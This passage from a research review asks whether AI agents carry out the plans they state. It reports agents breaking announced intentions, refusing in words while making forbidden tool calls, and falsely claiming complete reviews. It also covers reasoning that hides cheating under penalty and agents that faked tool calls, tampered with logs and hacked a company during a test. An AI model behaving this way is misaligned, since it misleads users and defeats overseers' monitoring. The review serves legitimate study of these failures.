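The penalty may even preserve the mismatch. Suppose the starting model promises a test in 80% of runs and writes it in half of those, but writes a test in only 10% of the runs without a promise. With β = 0.04, the best policy would still promise a test in 69% of runs but keep only 0.2% of those promises. Promises become slightly less common because, in the starting model, they made the agent more likely to write the test, which was the less successful choice. Most of them remain because a promise doesn't lower the reward if the agent skips the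 test anyway.

More general results support this. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that a penalty with any positive coefficient prevents total collapse into bad behaviour, but that the model can end up arbitrarily close to collapse as the coefficient shrinks. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove under certain assumptions that a fixed penalty cannot stop a model from concentrating on one strategy when the gap in reward is large enough relative to the coefficient. A strong penalty would prevent this, but also much of the improvement developers want from training.

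Some developers don't use a fixed reference model. To encourage exploration, *AgentMath* (2025) omits the penalty for drifting from a reference model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training. After each replacement, the drift up to that copy is no longer penalized.

### What the argument predicts

The argument most clearly predicts that outcome-based training will affect some planned steps more than others. An agent should keep the steps that help it earn the reward and lose those that reduce its chances or use up a limited number of actions. The argument doesn't predict whether the agent will keep a step that makes no difference to the reward, though noise or a slight disadvantage could eliminate it. Writing a failing test could fall into any of these groups, depending on the bug and on how well the model writes tests.

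A second prediction is that agents should keep making a promise after they stop acting on it if most runs contain the same promise or a reader rewards it. This is less certain where plans vary, because training can then compare runs with and without the promise. An agent might stop promising the test, which would make its plan match its actions again but still leave the user without a test.

Training on results may, but need not, make agents less faithful to their plans in general. All of a model's behaviour depends on the same weights, so an update from one run changes the probability of others. Huang and colleagues approximate the change in the log-probability of run *i* after an update on run *j* as η *A_j* (*U_i* · *U_j*), where η is the learning rate and each *U* is the gradient of that run's log-probability. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a success in one run also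 makes the other more likely. Training could make an agent more faithful if learning to keep useful promises leads it to keep useless ones too, or less faithful if a habit of skipping tests spreads to bugs where the test would have helped.

The sign of the expected reward may then be a poor guide to what a model learns. *Gradient Coupling* (2025) reports that agents trained with GRPO repeated some flawed actions more consistently, although such actions often appear more in failed runs than in successful ones and should on balance receive negative feedback. Results from trained models are also mixed. *GRPO-CARE* (2025) found that rewarding only the answer often made reasoning less coherent, while Hu and colleagues made thoughts and actions more consistent without a reward for consistency, by changing how they calculated the advantage.

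## What experiments show about training and divergence

The most direct test of the training view would train copies of one agent with different rewards and measure how closely each copy follows its plans as training goes on. A limited search found no study that does this for plans of several steps. The closest experiment uses a driving model that states one decision and then carries it out. Other studies follow agents through training but look at their reasoning from turn to turn, and many more look at the reasons models give for their answers.

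### A one-step plan under different rewards

In *DriveMA*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that looks at camera images, states a driving decision, and then writes out the car's positions over the next five seconds. The decision covers speed (stop, slow down, hold or accelerate) and steering, such as going straight or changing lanes. It applies to the whole five seconds, so it works as a one-step plan. A rule-based program turns the positions into a description of the car's motion and scores how well it matches the decision, so nobody has to guess the model's intention from free text.

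The model first learned from recordings of expert drivers, but after this stage its decisions and paths still conflicted at times. At one green light, it output a decision to accelerate and then a path on which the car hardly moved. Zheng and colleagues trained copies of this model by reinforcement learning, using different combinations of three rewards: one for a good path, one for a correct decision, and one for agreement between the two.

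| Rewards used in reinforcement learning | Agreement between decision and path | Driving score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 91.31% | 7.893 |
| Path | 88.50% | 8.009 |
| Path and decision | 91.32% | 8.038 |
| Path and agreement | 98.80% | 8.052 |
| Path, decision and agreement | 98.79% | 8.060 |

When Zheng and colleagues rewarded only the path, the model drove better but kept to its own decisions slightly less. Disagreement rose by about a third, from 8.7% to 11.5%. The training view predicts this result, and the comparison is controlled because every copy started from the same model. But the increase is only 2.8 points, and the study gives one figure per condition with no margin of error, so chance could account for some of it.

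When training rewarded both the path and the decision, agreement stayed where it had started, even though nothing rewarded agreement itself. This suggests why agreement fell when training rewarded only the path. In this training method, each reward adjusts only the text it scores, so the path reward alone could improve the paths while the decisions stayed much the same. A better path would then sometimes contradict a poor decision. If so, part of the lost agreement came from paths that corrected the model's bad decisions. Counting how often the path was better than the decision in the new disagreements would test this.

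Separate scorers can also make an agent's actions diverge from its plan, as in the earlier bug-fixing example. That didn't happen here, probably because both scorers favoured the same way of driving.

The study credits the plan and the actions separately, so it is a poor match for ordinary outcome-based training, in which they share one score. Zheng and colleagues also tried ordinary GRPO, but only with all three rewards, and agreement reached 95.95%. Their comparison does not include ordinary GRPO with a reward for the path alone, the case that the training view is mostly about.

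A drop of 2.8 points would matter more in a longer plan. If an agent's chance of carrying out each of ten steps fell from 91.3% to 88.5%, its chance of carrying out all ten would fall from 40% to 29%. But the driving study gives no evidence that the drop would repeat at every step, because the model writes its path immediately after its decision, with no new observations in between.

### Rewarding the words instead of the actions

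*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes another driving model, which writes out its reasoning before its path. Its developers trained it with a reward for reasoning quality, both alone and combined with other rewards. The reasoning reward raised the average reasoning score from 3.1 to 4.5. But when it was the only reward, the paths became less accurate and agreed with the reasoning less than before training.

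This is nearly the reverse of outcome-based training, because the reward depended on the words and not on the driving. It is a real case of the theoretical danger in the previous section, that a reader might reward attractive plans without checking the actions. The result also suggests that a developer who adds a score for good plans, out of worry that outcome-based training neglects them, could make the agent follow its plans less.

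Rewarding agreement directly may have drawbacks. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested a later model, Alpamayo-1.5-10B, on questions about cause and effect in driving scenes, and attributes a loss of 33.7 percentage points to the model's reinforcement learning. It suggests that the reward for agreement between reasoning and path is responsible, but this remains a hypothesis because the same training also rewarded the quality of the reasoning and of the path. *DriveMA* varied only the agreement reward, and its driving score rose slightly, but that score doesn't measure whether a model can still answer questions.

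*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) examines whether better driving after reinforcement learning comes with better reasoning, by comparing a model trained on demonstrations with the same kind of model after further training on driving results. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the reasoning had also improved. But the paths also improved in many cases where the reasoning had stayed the same or become worse, and the paper describes the link between the two as inconclusive. Agreement between reasoning and path may not have fallen in these cases, because a statement like "Slow down for the pedestrian" fits many different paths, and a model can refine its braking a good deal without contradicting it.

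### Agents that act over many turns

*RAGEN* tracked small agents over 200 training updates. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, Qwen2.5-0.5B's reasoning per response shrank from an average of 307 tokens to 105 after 100 updates and 90 after 200. On a simple gambling task with two options, it fell from 66 tokens to 18. When the options had misleading names, it fell only from 69 to 31, so the agents kept more of their reasoning where they needed it more.

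An agent trained without reasoning solved 20.7% of the Sokoban puzzles, compared with 21.5% for one trained with it. The reward therefore did little to encourage the agent to keep writing out its reasoning.

Shorter reasoning can be just as faithful as longer reasoning. If an agent writes only "push the box left" and then pushes the box left, its action matches its plan completely. But a shorter plan gives users less to compare with the agent's actions.

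The follow-up study, *RAGEN-2*, tracked how well a program could match the agent's reasoning to the prompt that produced it as training went on. With Qwen2.5-3B, the matching got worse before the agent's success rate did. The reasoning still varied from one attempt to the next, so a developer who monitored only that variety would have missed the change.

The study then varied the training signal. It ranked tasks by how much the reward differed between attempts, split them into four groups, and trained a separate agent on each. Success and the match between reasoning and prompt were both highest in the group where rewards varied most, and both fell steadily as the variation decreased. This is good evidence that a weak reward signal makes reasoning generic. But the measure compares reasoning with the task, not with the actions. An agent could write "look around, then take the best available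 action" for every task and always follow that plan, but nobody could use the plan to predict what it was about to do.

### Agreement can rise while influence falls

An agent's words and actions may come to match more closely even as the words influence the actions less. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* They trained Qwen3 models on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (a simulated science laboratory) and BFCL (a test of software tool use). Some models learned by imitating successful runs and others by GRPO. At various checkpoints, each model chose an action twice, once after writing its reasoning and once without reasoning.

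As training progressed, the model increasingly made the same choice whether it reasoned first or acted immediately. Reasoning still helped, but its advantage did not grow, so most of the improvement also appeared when the model wrote nothing before acting.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also replaced the model's reasoning with a passage from a different situation that led to a different action. Later checkpoints were more likely to take the action that suited the original situation despite the new passage. This trend appeared under both kinds of training. The paper presents it as curves and gives no single figure for its size.

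This experiment concerns the reasoning just before an action, and three of its features make its results hard to apply to how outcome rewards affect plans.

- Imitation produced the same trend as reinforcement learning. Imitation has no reward for the result of the model's own attempts, so such a reward cannot be the only cause.
- The replacement reasoning came from another situation. ALFWorld prompts list the actions currently available, and a passage from elsewhere may recommend one that isn't on the list. A better-trained agent would be right to reject it. Swapping between two available actions, as Li and colleagues did with their A-first and B-first plans, would be fairer.
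- The prompts contained the task and recent history but no opening plan. Liu, Wang and colleagues conclude that trained agents rely more on the prompt. If the plan were part of the prompt, the same tendency could make it more influential.

They think the prompt's length is part of the cause. When their models chose an action, nearly 80% of the attention (the weight a model gives to each earlier piece of text) went to the prompt and the rest to the reasoning. On mathematics, medical and science questions with short prompts, the choices made with and without reasoning did not become more alike during training.

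Resistance to replaced reasoning no longer grew over training when 30% of examples trained only the reasoning and not the action text. Under GRPO, this change also raised Qwen3-4B's success rate on unfamiliar household tasks from 44% to 52%, and Qwen3-8B's from 86% to 89%. The reward was the same, so the choice of which text to train with it may matter as much as what it measures.

### Cases where training may help

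A model that hasn't been trained on a task can fail to act on its own conclusions. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, had Gemma2 27B repeatedly choose among buttons with unknown payouts. They prompted it to calculate a value for each button, using a standard formula that adds a bonus for rarely tried buttons, and then press the button with the highest value. The model identified the right button in 87% of cases. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

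The formula is a kind of plan given to the model, which could carry out every part except the last. Schmied and colleagues' reinforcement learning did not create this gap, because the figures come from before that training.

The smaller 2B and 9B versions of Gemma2 were then trained with rewards from the buttons. The 2B model tried fewer different buttons after 10,000 updates, but after 30,000 its coverage of the available buttons was 12% higher than at the start. In histories with up to ten repetitions of one button, training also reduced how often it chose the most frequent button, from 70% of the time to 35%. Adding a reward of 1 for pressing each untried button raised coverage from about 50% to 70%, so the choice of reward affected which part of a sensible strategy the agent carried out.

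Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the gap between knowing and doing. This is plausible, because an agent that explores more is acting more as the formula recommends. But their main results after training measure exploration and lost winnings in the smaller models, while the 87% and 21% figures come from the 27B model. An agent could explore more without acting on its own calculations more often. Running the formula test on the same model before and after training would show whether the gap narrows.

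Even if the gap did narrow, that would fit the earlier argument about rewards. Following the formula earns more money, so rewarding money should strengthen that behavior. Agreement also rose without being rewarded when Hu and colleagues changed the advantage calculation.

### Written reasons before and after training

Most comparisons of models before and after training are about the reasons a model gives for a decision or an answer, not its plans for later actions. They provide only indirect evidence about plans, but some isolate the effect of the reward better than the studies of agents do.

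*Why2Speak* trained Qwen3-8B to decide when to intervene and measured how much the decision depended on the model's written reasons. The measure was 0.126 before reinforcement learning. It fell to 0.046 with a reward for correct decisions, and to 0.080 when the reward included a bonus for relying on the written reasons. The two trained versions had the same starting point and settings, so the difference between them reflects the bonus. The paper calls these changes modest. The reward for correct decisions also did not clearly improve those decisions, so the reasons seem to have lost influence without much benefit.

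The effect of training on reasons varies a good deal by task. Yu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-3B at the start and end of outcome-based training on 40 kinds of puzzle. They measured whether an outside observer could reach the answer from the reasoning alone. This measure declined on 17 kinds and stayed level or improved on the other 23. Both this measure and the influence of the reasoning on the answer improved on the puzzles where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

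Their explanation is that the model could solve many of the puzzles without written reasoning, so training could raise its accuracy without changing that reasoning. The largest gains probably came on puzzles where it had to learn to work through the steps. If this carries over from reasons to plans, outcome-based training should improve fidelity most on tasks that an agent cannot do without its plan, and little or not at all on routine ones.

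Two other studies of reasons reach different results, partly because they mean different things by "faithful".

- *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) examined models that answer questions about images. A language-model judge found that their reasoning generally became less faithful during reinforcement learning, even when the questions contained nothing misleading. More varied training data reduced the decline in some conditions but didn't remove it.
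- *FaithRL* (2026) counted the share of reasoning steps that the evidence supported. Ordinary GRPO brought no meaningful change in this share, while a method designed to reward supported steps raised it from 51.4% to 82.5%. A model can support every step with evidence and still give an answer that doesn't follow from them, so this result is compatible with a decline in the other study.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether models mentioned the hints that had changed their answers. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026), a study of models that rate image quality, cites that paper as evidence that outcome-based training raises accuracy without making reasoning faithful. That summary omits an early rise in how often models mentioned the hints, which levelled off far short of full disclosure. The finding is about whether models disclose their reasons. It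 doesn't show whether they follow their plans, because a model could leave out a hint and still carry out every step of a plan.

Penalising the reasoning itself can make it a worse guide to behaviour. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat the tests. With enough of this training, the model still cheated, but its reasoning often no longer revealed the intention. Although this experiment also concerned reasons, its result resembles that of *Alpamayo-R1*, in that training aimed at the text changed the text without making the behaviour match. Anyone who scores plans during training should therefore check the actions as well.

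### Comparing finished models

Comparisons of reasoning models with ordinary ones give mixed evidence about the effect of training. DeepSeek-R1 complied with SWE-agent's standard plan less than DeepSeek-V3 did, but the reasoning model in the poker study never contradicted the decision it had just stated.

Neither result isolates the effect of the reward, because finished models also differ in their training data, their usual length of reasoning and their skill with tools. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues measured compliance with a plan given in the prompt, so even a comparison that did isolate it would not show how training affects whether agents follow plans they write themselves.

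### What a test on plans would need

The effect of outcome-based training on fidelity is still unknown for plans of several steps. *DriveMA* makes a small decline plausible in the one-step case, and the results on written reasons suggest that the effect probably differs between tasks. Neither measures how often an agent diverges from a multi-step plan it has written.

A suitable and fairly simple experiment would train copies of an agent that already plans before acting. Researchers would reward one copy only for the result and another for both the result and following the plan. A third copy could imitate successful runs for the same number of updates, to show how much of any change comes from extra training of any sort. Each copy would attempt the same tasks at several checkpoints.

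The copies should carry out both the plans they write themselves and a fixed set from the starting model. Otherwise an agent that learned to write shorter or vaguer plans would appear to have become more faithful. The fixed plans should include steps that help the agent earn the reward, steps that hinder it and steps that make no difference, because the argument from the reward predicts a different result for each. Dong and colleagues separate cases where an agent reasons correctly but acts wrongly from cases where it acts correctly despite wrong reasoning. The same distinction would show whether training was changing the plans or the actions.

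The experiment would also need about 1,800 independent pass-or-fail judgements for each copy at each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop like the one in *DriveMA*, from 91.3% to 88.5%. It would need more if the verifier made mistakes as often as the one Oota and colleagues used on ALFWorld probably does.

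## Whether agents disclose their departures

A user who hears about a departure from a plan can object to it, or at least check what it changed. The agent in the running example said it would run the full test suite but ran only one test. It could have told the user before or after making the change, said nothing, or claimed that it had run the whole suite.

### Four kinds of disclosure

| Disclosure | What the user reads | Evidence needed |
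|---|---|---|
| Announced beforehand | "The suite is slow, so I'll run one test instead" | A message to the user that comes before the test in the trace |
| Reported afterwards | "I ran one test, not the full suite" | A later message that names the change and agrees with the trace |
| Left unmentioned | "I fixed the parser" | Every message the user received, none of which mentions the change |
| Denied | "I ran the full suite and it passed" | A specific claim, and a trace complete enough to show that it is false |

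The first two labels depend on where the agent wrote the statement. A change that the agent mentions only in its private reasoning is unannounced to the user.

Whether an agent's report or denial is accurate also depends on timing. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both practice cases. The agent had run earlier versions of the program, but the file it delivered differed from all of them. A checker who only looked for a run in the trace would have accepted the report. *AgentDecept* (2026) therefore compares an agent's report with tool records in time order, and keeps honestly reported failures separate from misleading reports.

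### Why a mismatch does not show intent

A false report may be a mistake. The agent may have misread the relevant result, or the scaffold may have cut it from the context. An agent may also repeat a false claim from a subagent, a second agent that it has assigned part of the task. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, quote a statement in Anthropic's documentation that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

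*DecepEval* (2026) says that deception occurs when an agent misrepresents the situation to pursue its objectives. An agent's plan, trace and false summary show that it misrepresented the situation, but not that it did so to pursue an objective. Smyth and colleagues avoid this problem by asking only whether a report contradicts the agent's own records, which is enough for a user deciding whether to trust the report.

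Other evidence can make intent more or less likely, such as whether the agent tried to hide something. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a group that evaluates AI agents, rates incidents separately for how far an agent knowingly exceeded its bounds and for what it did to avoid detection, such as erasing evidence. A second kind of evidence is how the agent's behavior changes with its incentives. *AgentDecept* pairs tasks that put the agent under pressure with matched versions that don't. If false reports were much more common under pressure, forgetfulness would be a poor explanation. A third kind is a private plan to say one thing and do another.

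### Private plans and public announcements

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play games for ten rounds. At the start of each round, every agent privately wrote down its intended action and its reasoning. The agents then took turns announcing their intentions to each other, and each chose an action. The prompt for that choice restated the agent's own plan and announcement, so agents that broke their word could still see both.

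In the main comparison, all five agents in a group ran on the same model: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick. Each model played six games, with 20 repeats of each, for a total of 1,000 choices per model and game. Three of the games offer only two actions:

- In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally. Each does better by ordering the expensive dish, but all do better if everyone orders the cheap one.
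- In El Farol Bar, going out is worthwhile only if fewer than half the group goes.
- In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone suffers a large loss unless at least one player gives up a small reward.

The next table adds up Shi and colleagues' published categories to show how often the final action matched each earlier statement.

| Game | Model | Matched the announcement | Matched the private plan |
|---|---|---|---|
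| Diner's Dilemma | GPT-5.2 | 3.3% | 99.9% |
| Diner's Dilemma | Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.3% | 99.5% |
| Diner's Dilemma | Llama 4 Maverick | 1.6% | 99.4% |
| El Farol Bar | GPT-5.2 | 50.7% | 61.5% |
| El Farol Bar | Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.4% | 68.4% |
| El Farol Bar | Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4% | 100.0% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | GPT-5.2 | 70.8% | 53.7% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.1% | 64.4% |
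| Volunteer's Dilemma | Llama 4 Maverick | 34.3% | 90.5% |

In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 almost always followed its private plan and almost never did what it had announced. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, it kept to its announcement more often than to its plan. A fidelity score therefore means little unless researchers specify which statement they compared with the action.

Agents broke announcements in 17 combinations of model and game across the six games. In 13 of these, the agent's private plan already differed from most of the announcements it went on to break, and in seven the share was above 90%. The paper claims a share above 96% for GPT-5.2 in El Farol Bar, but the figure in its detailed results is only 32%. The rate of broken announcements varied widely between games, from 10% in a game about sharing a fishing lake to 99% in El Farol Bar for Llama, and from none to 62% for Claude.

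The prompts probably made such splits more common. The first prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, and told it to maximise its own outcome. Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates for agents in ordinary use.

Even a planned mismatch can be hard to interpret. In the Diner's Dilemma, the Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left all five better off than if they had kept their word. When GPT-5.2's agents broke their announcements in El Farol Bar, the break was not in their private plan about two-thirds of the time. They had heard the others' announcements by the time they chose, so some may have sensibly changed their minds about going to a crowded bar.

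An agent can also become more faithful to its announcements without changing its actions. Claude's agents broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma but only 6% in the second, because they had stopped announcing that they would order the cheap dish. Their payoffs show that they ordered the expensive dish nearly every time in both rounds.

For a coding agent, the plan a user approves is like the public announcement, and the reasoning the user never sees is like the private plan. An agent could follow its reasoning perfectly while routinely doing something other than what it told the user it would do. The near-perfect match between decisions and actions in the poker study doesn't rule this out, because those agents didn't separately tell anyone what they would do.

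### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A refusal is also a statement about what the agent will do. In *When Saying "No" Is Not Enough*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) found that agents built on several leading models wrote refusals that complied with policy but still proposed unsafe tool calls. The agents sometimes kept proposing such calls after refusing, even when earlier ones had been blocked. Someone who read only the conversation would think the agent was safe, when the software that blocked its calls may have prevented the harm.

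In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how often a model both refuses a request and makes a forbidden tool call in the same run. They gave six models improper requests in fields such as medicine, finance and law, along with tools that could carry them out. With a neutral system prompt, GPT-5.2 both refused and made a forbidden call in 21% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt stressed safety and rose to 28% when it encouraged tool use. None of the other five models exceeded 9% under any prompt.

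These rates are low partly because the models often didn't refuse. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a forbidden call in 7% of the runs in which it refused.

Cartagena and Teixeira scored refusal from the agent's first message after its last tool call. Many of the agents scored as refusing may therefore have fetched the confidential records first and then declined to reveal them, which is a different failure from refusing and then acting anyway. In a third of the runs, software blocked forbidden calls and returned a denial, so some agents that appeared to refuse may only have passed that denial on to the user. To tell whether an agent disclosed its attempt to get the records, a reader would have to check whether its final message admitted it.

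Two other studies compare refusals and actions from separate runs.

- Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open-weight models matched harmful requests with and without tools. Of the requests that a model refused in plain chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call in the matched run.
- Yu (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested two models on 1,500 simulated financial scenarios. Both obeyed the rules perfectly when they could only write text. Once they had tools, they broke the rules in up to 85% of cases.

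Neither study shows an agent refusing a request and then carrying it out, because the refusals and the actions came from different runs. Gupta and colleagues also worded their prompts differently when the model had tools, naming particular tools to use. The results show that a model's refusals in chat are a poor predictor of what it will do with tools.

An agent's actions can also contradict its private reasoning. In *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti describe agents that recognise a move as unsafe under the variant's unusual rules and play it anyway, though this misleads nobody. Cartagena and Teixeira describe a more worrying case, in which Claude recognised a request as an attempt to get around its safety rules and wrote that it should follow proper security practices. It then decided that the system's access controls would stop anything improper, and tried to read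 four sets of production credentials. Claude did say in its reasoning that it would use its tools, but it described this as legitimate work. A monitor that looked only for an admission of wrongdoing could have missed the attempt.

### Reports of work that was not done

Smyth and colleagues tested what agents say when they have skipped part of a job. They asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code for a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs, and to explain how they had scoped the review. The collections fit within every model's context. A file counted as covered if the agent or any of its subagents saw at least one line unique to it, so an agent could skim heavily and still get full credit.

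Agents left at least one file completely unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). The table shows what they told the user in those runs, for six of the models and for all 12 together.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Admitted the gap | Left it unmentioned | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 41.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 35.0% | 13.3% | 51.7% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
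| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 17.3% | 18.7% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3.8% | 39.7% | 56.4% |
| All 12 models | 774 | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

The last three columns show how often each model reported a departure afterwards, didn't mention it, or denied it. Grok-4.6 admitted the gap in less than a quarter of its incomplete runs, yet it would look by far the most honest of the six models if only false claims were counted. Claude Opus 5 never left a gap unmentioned, but it falsely claimed a complete review more often than it admitted an incomplete one.

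False claims of completeness often hid real problems. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more (77%), but their users had been warned.

These rates are probably higher than they would be on everyday tasks. The researchers made the collections large and complicated because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. The agents were departing from a user's request, so the results do not measure how often they would misreport a step from their own plan.

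Requiring the agents to use subagents increased coverage but did not make their reports on runs that were still incomplete more honest. In the Claude models, the share of incomplete runs with a misleading report rose. This would be expected if a main agent accepts its subagents' claims without checking them, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models for "false completion claims", and OpenAI lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours it found in GPT-5.6's coding work. OpenAI has attributed similar false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful.

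### Reports from everyday use

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined reports that coding agents gave developers in real conversations. Of 435 sampled reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or did not support. That figure has a margin of sampling error of about 4.5 percentage points. One researcher labelled the reports and another checked the labels, which is a weaker check than having two people label them separately.

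Only some of these claims concern skipped steps. In one conversation, the agent changed some code and wrote that the change would ensure that certain database tables existed. It had made the change but was wrong about the result, because the new code discarded every command that would have created a table. The 37% also includes claims that went beyond the evidence but might still have been true.

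Yang and colleagues separately studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated the task's success. Users sent an average of 4.3 further messages to deal with each disputed claim. The sample excludes false claims that no user noticed, so it is weak evidence of how often agents correct themselves, but it does show that some agents report a departure only when challenged.

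Users also report that agents misrepresent what they have done. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, counts 679 such cases (10.3%). In one, an agent said it had updated 15 files, and the user later discovered that it had not updated one of them. Complaints can't show how often this happens across all tasks, because users seldom write about accurate reports.

An agent's admission of failure seems much more trustworthy than its claim of success. In *AgentSWE*, the record did not support nine of the final reports, and all nine claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. With only 21 such reports, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 13%. But the pattern makes sense if training rewards the appearance of success, and it suggests that people with limited time should check claims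 of completion first.

### When the record itself is unreliable

All of these studies assume that the execution trace is accurate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation during a cybersecurity test cooperated to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which found that agents had tried to tamper with logs. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

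Some of the written reasoning was still informative. A discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* quotes the reasoning of an agent that worked out what another agent was probably doing, called it malicious and plainly stated its decision not to take part. One example cannot show how often the participants stated their decisions in their reasoning. Where agents can write false entries into their own transcripts, an investigator needs a separate record of the tool calls, made by software that the agents cannot alter, before deciding whether a report is honest.

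## When departing from a plan is the right choice

An agent can be wrong to depart from its plan even if it discloses the departure honestly. Long before language models existed, philosophers and computer scientists asked when a rational agent should keep to its plan or reconsider it.

### Older theories of commitment

In 1987, the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions play a role in reasoning that beliefs and desires cannot play on their own. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention), Rao and Georgeff (1991) summarise his view as treating intentions as partial plans that an agent commits to carrying out. A committed agent does not readily reconsider its plan, just as someone who has decided to take the morning train doesn't reconsider the whole journey at every street corner. Because the plan is partial, the agent can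 fill in its details without departing from it.

Computer programs can need commitments too. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) uses the example of a program that schedules landings at an airport. If the program recalculates the best sequence after every change in the wind, it wastes time, and the wind may change again before it finishes. But if it never recalculates, it may keep to a sequence that no longer works. The paper describes three kinds of agent, which differ in what can make them drop a commitment.

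| Agent | What can make it drop a commitment | Example: a planned run of the full test suite |
|---|---|---|
| Blindly committed | No change in belief or desire that conflicts with the commitment | Keeps trying to run the suite after the test server goes down |
| Single-minded | A change in its beliefs | Drops the run because the server is down |
| Open-minded | A change in its beliefs or desires | Also drops the run if it comes to care more about finishing quickly |

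A commitment can also include conditions for dropping it. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) analyses when an agent may drop a goal. A "fanatically" committed agent keeps a goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or never can. An agent with a weaker, "relativized" commitment may also drop the goal when a specified condition holds. For example, a coding agent could plan to "run the full suite unless it takes more than ten minutes". Stopping after ten minutes would then be consistent with the plan the user read.

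How often an agent should reconsider its plan depends on how fast its world changes. *Introducing the Tileworld* describes a simulated robot in a changing, unpredictable world, where both the robot and the world can be adjusted. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified Tileworld to compare *bold* agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with *cautious* agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because reconsidering took time and rarely led to a better plan. As the world changed faster, cautious agents began to outperform bold ones.

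Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, let the agent choose how cautious to be as it works. Ideally, it would reconsider only when doing so would change its intentions. It can't know this in advance, so it estimates the value of deliberation as

value = expected improvement in the next action − cost of the time spent deliberating

and deliberates only if the result is positive. They report that this agent outperformed agents with a fixed policy in the Tileworld.

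In their control loop, the agent carries out the next action in its plan unless it has reconsidered the plan and made a new one. A ReAct agent has no such default. Drifting from a plan without reconsidering it is neither bold nor cautious.

In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued that plans are resources for action and do not determine it. People work out what to do from the situation they are in, and use a plan to orient themselves. This describes a ReAct agent with a plan in its context fairly well, and it suggests that many mismatches between a plan and a trace are normal. But a user who approved a plan because it included a test needs to know whether the agent will actually run the test, and Suchman's account gives no assurance that it will.

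### Fixed and revised plans in current agents

Oota and colleagues provide a rough modern version of the comparison between bold and cautious agents. One of their executors follows its first plan to the end, while another can revise the remaining steps after each result. The table shows the percentage of tasks each completed, with the fixed plan first.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
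|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 55.6 → 63.3 | 55.0 → 66.2 | 51.5 → 55.0 |
| Mind2Web | 4.8 → 5.3 | 3.6 → 3.2 | 14.7 → 11.4 |
| SWE-bench | 37.2 → 39.5 | 30.3 → 23.9 | 24.7 → 17.0 |
| WebArena | 37.2 → 38.9 | 36.4 → 31.5 | 29.0 → 36.4 |

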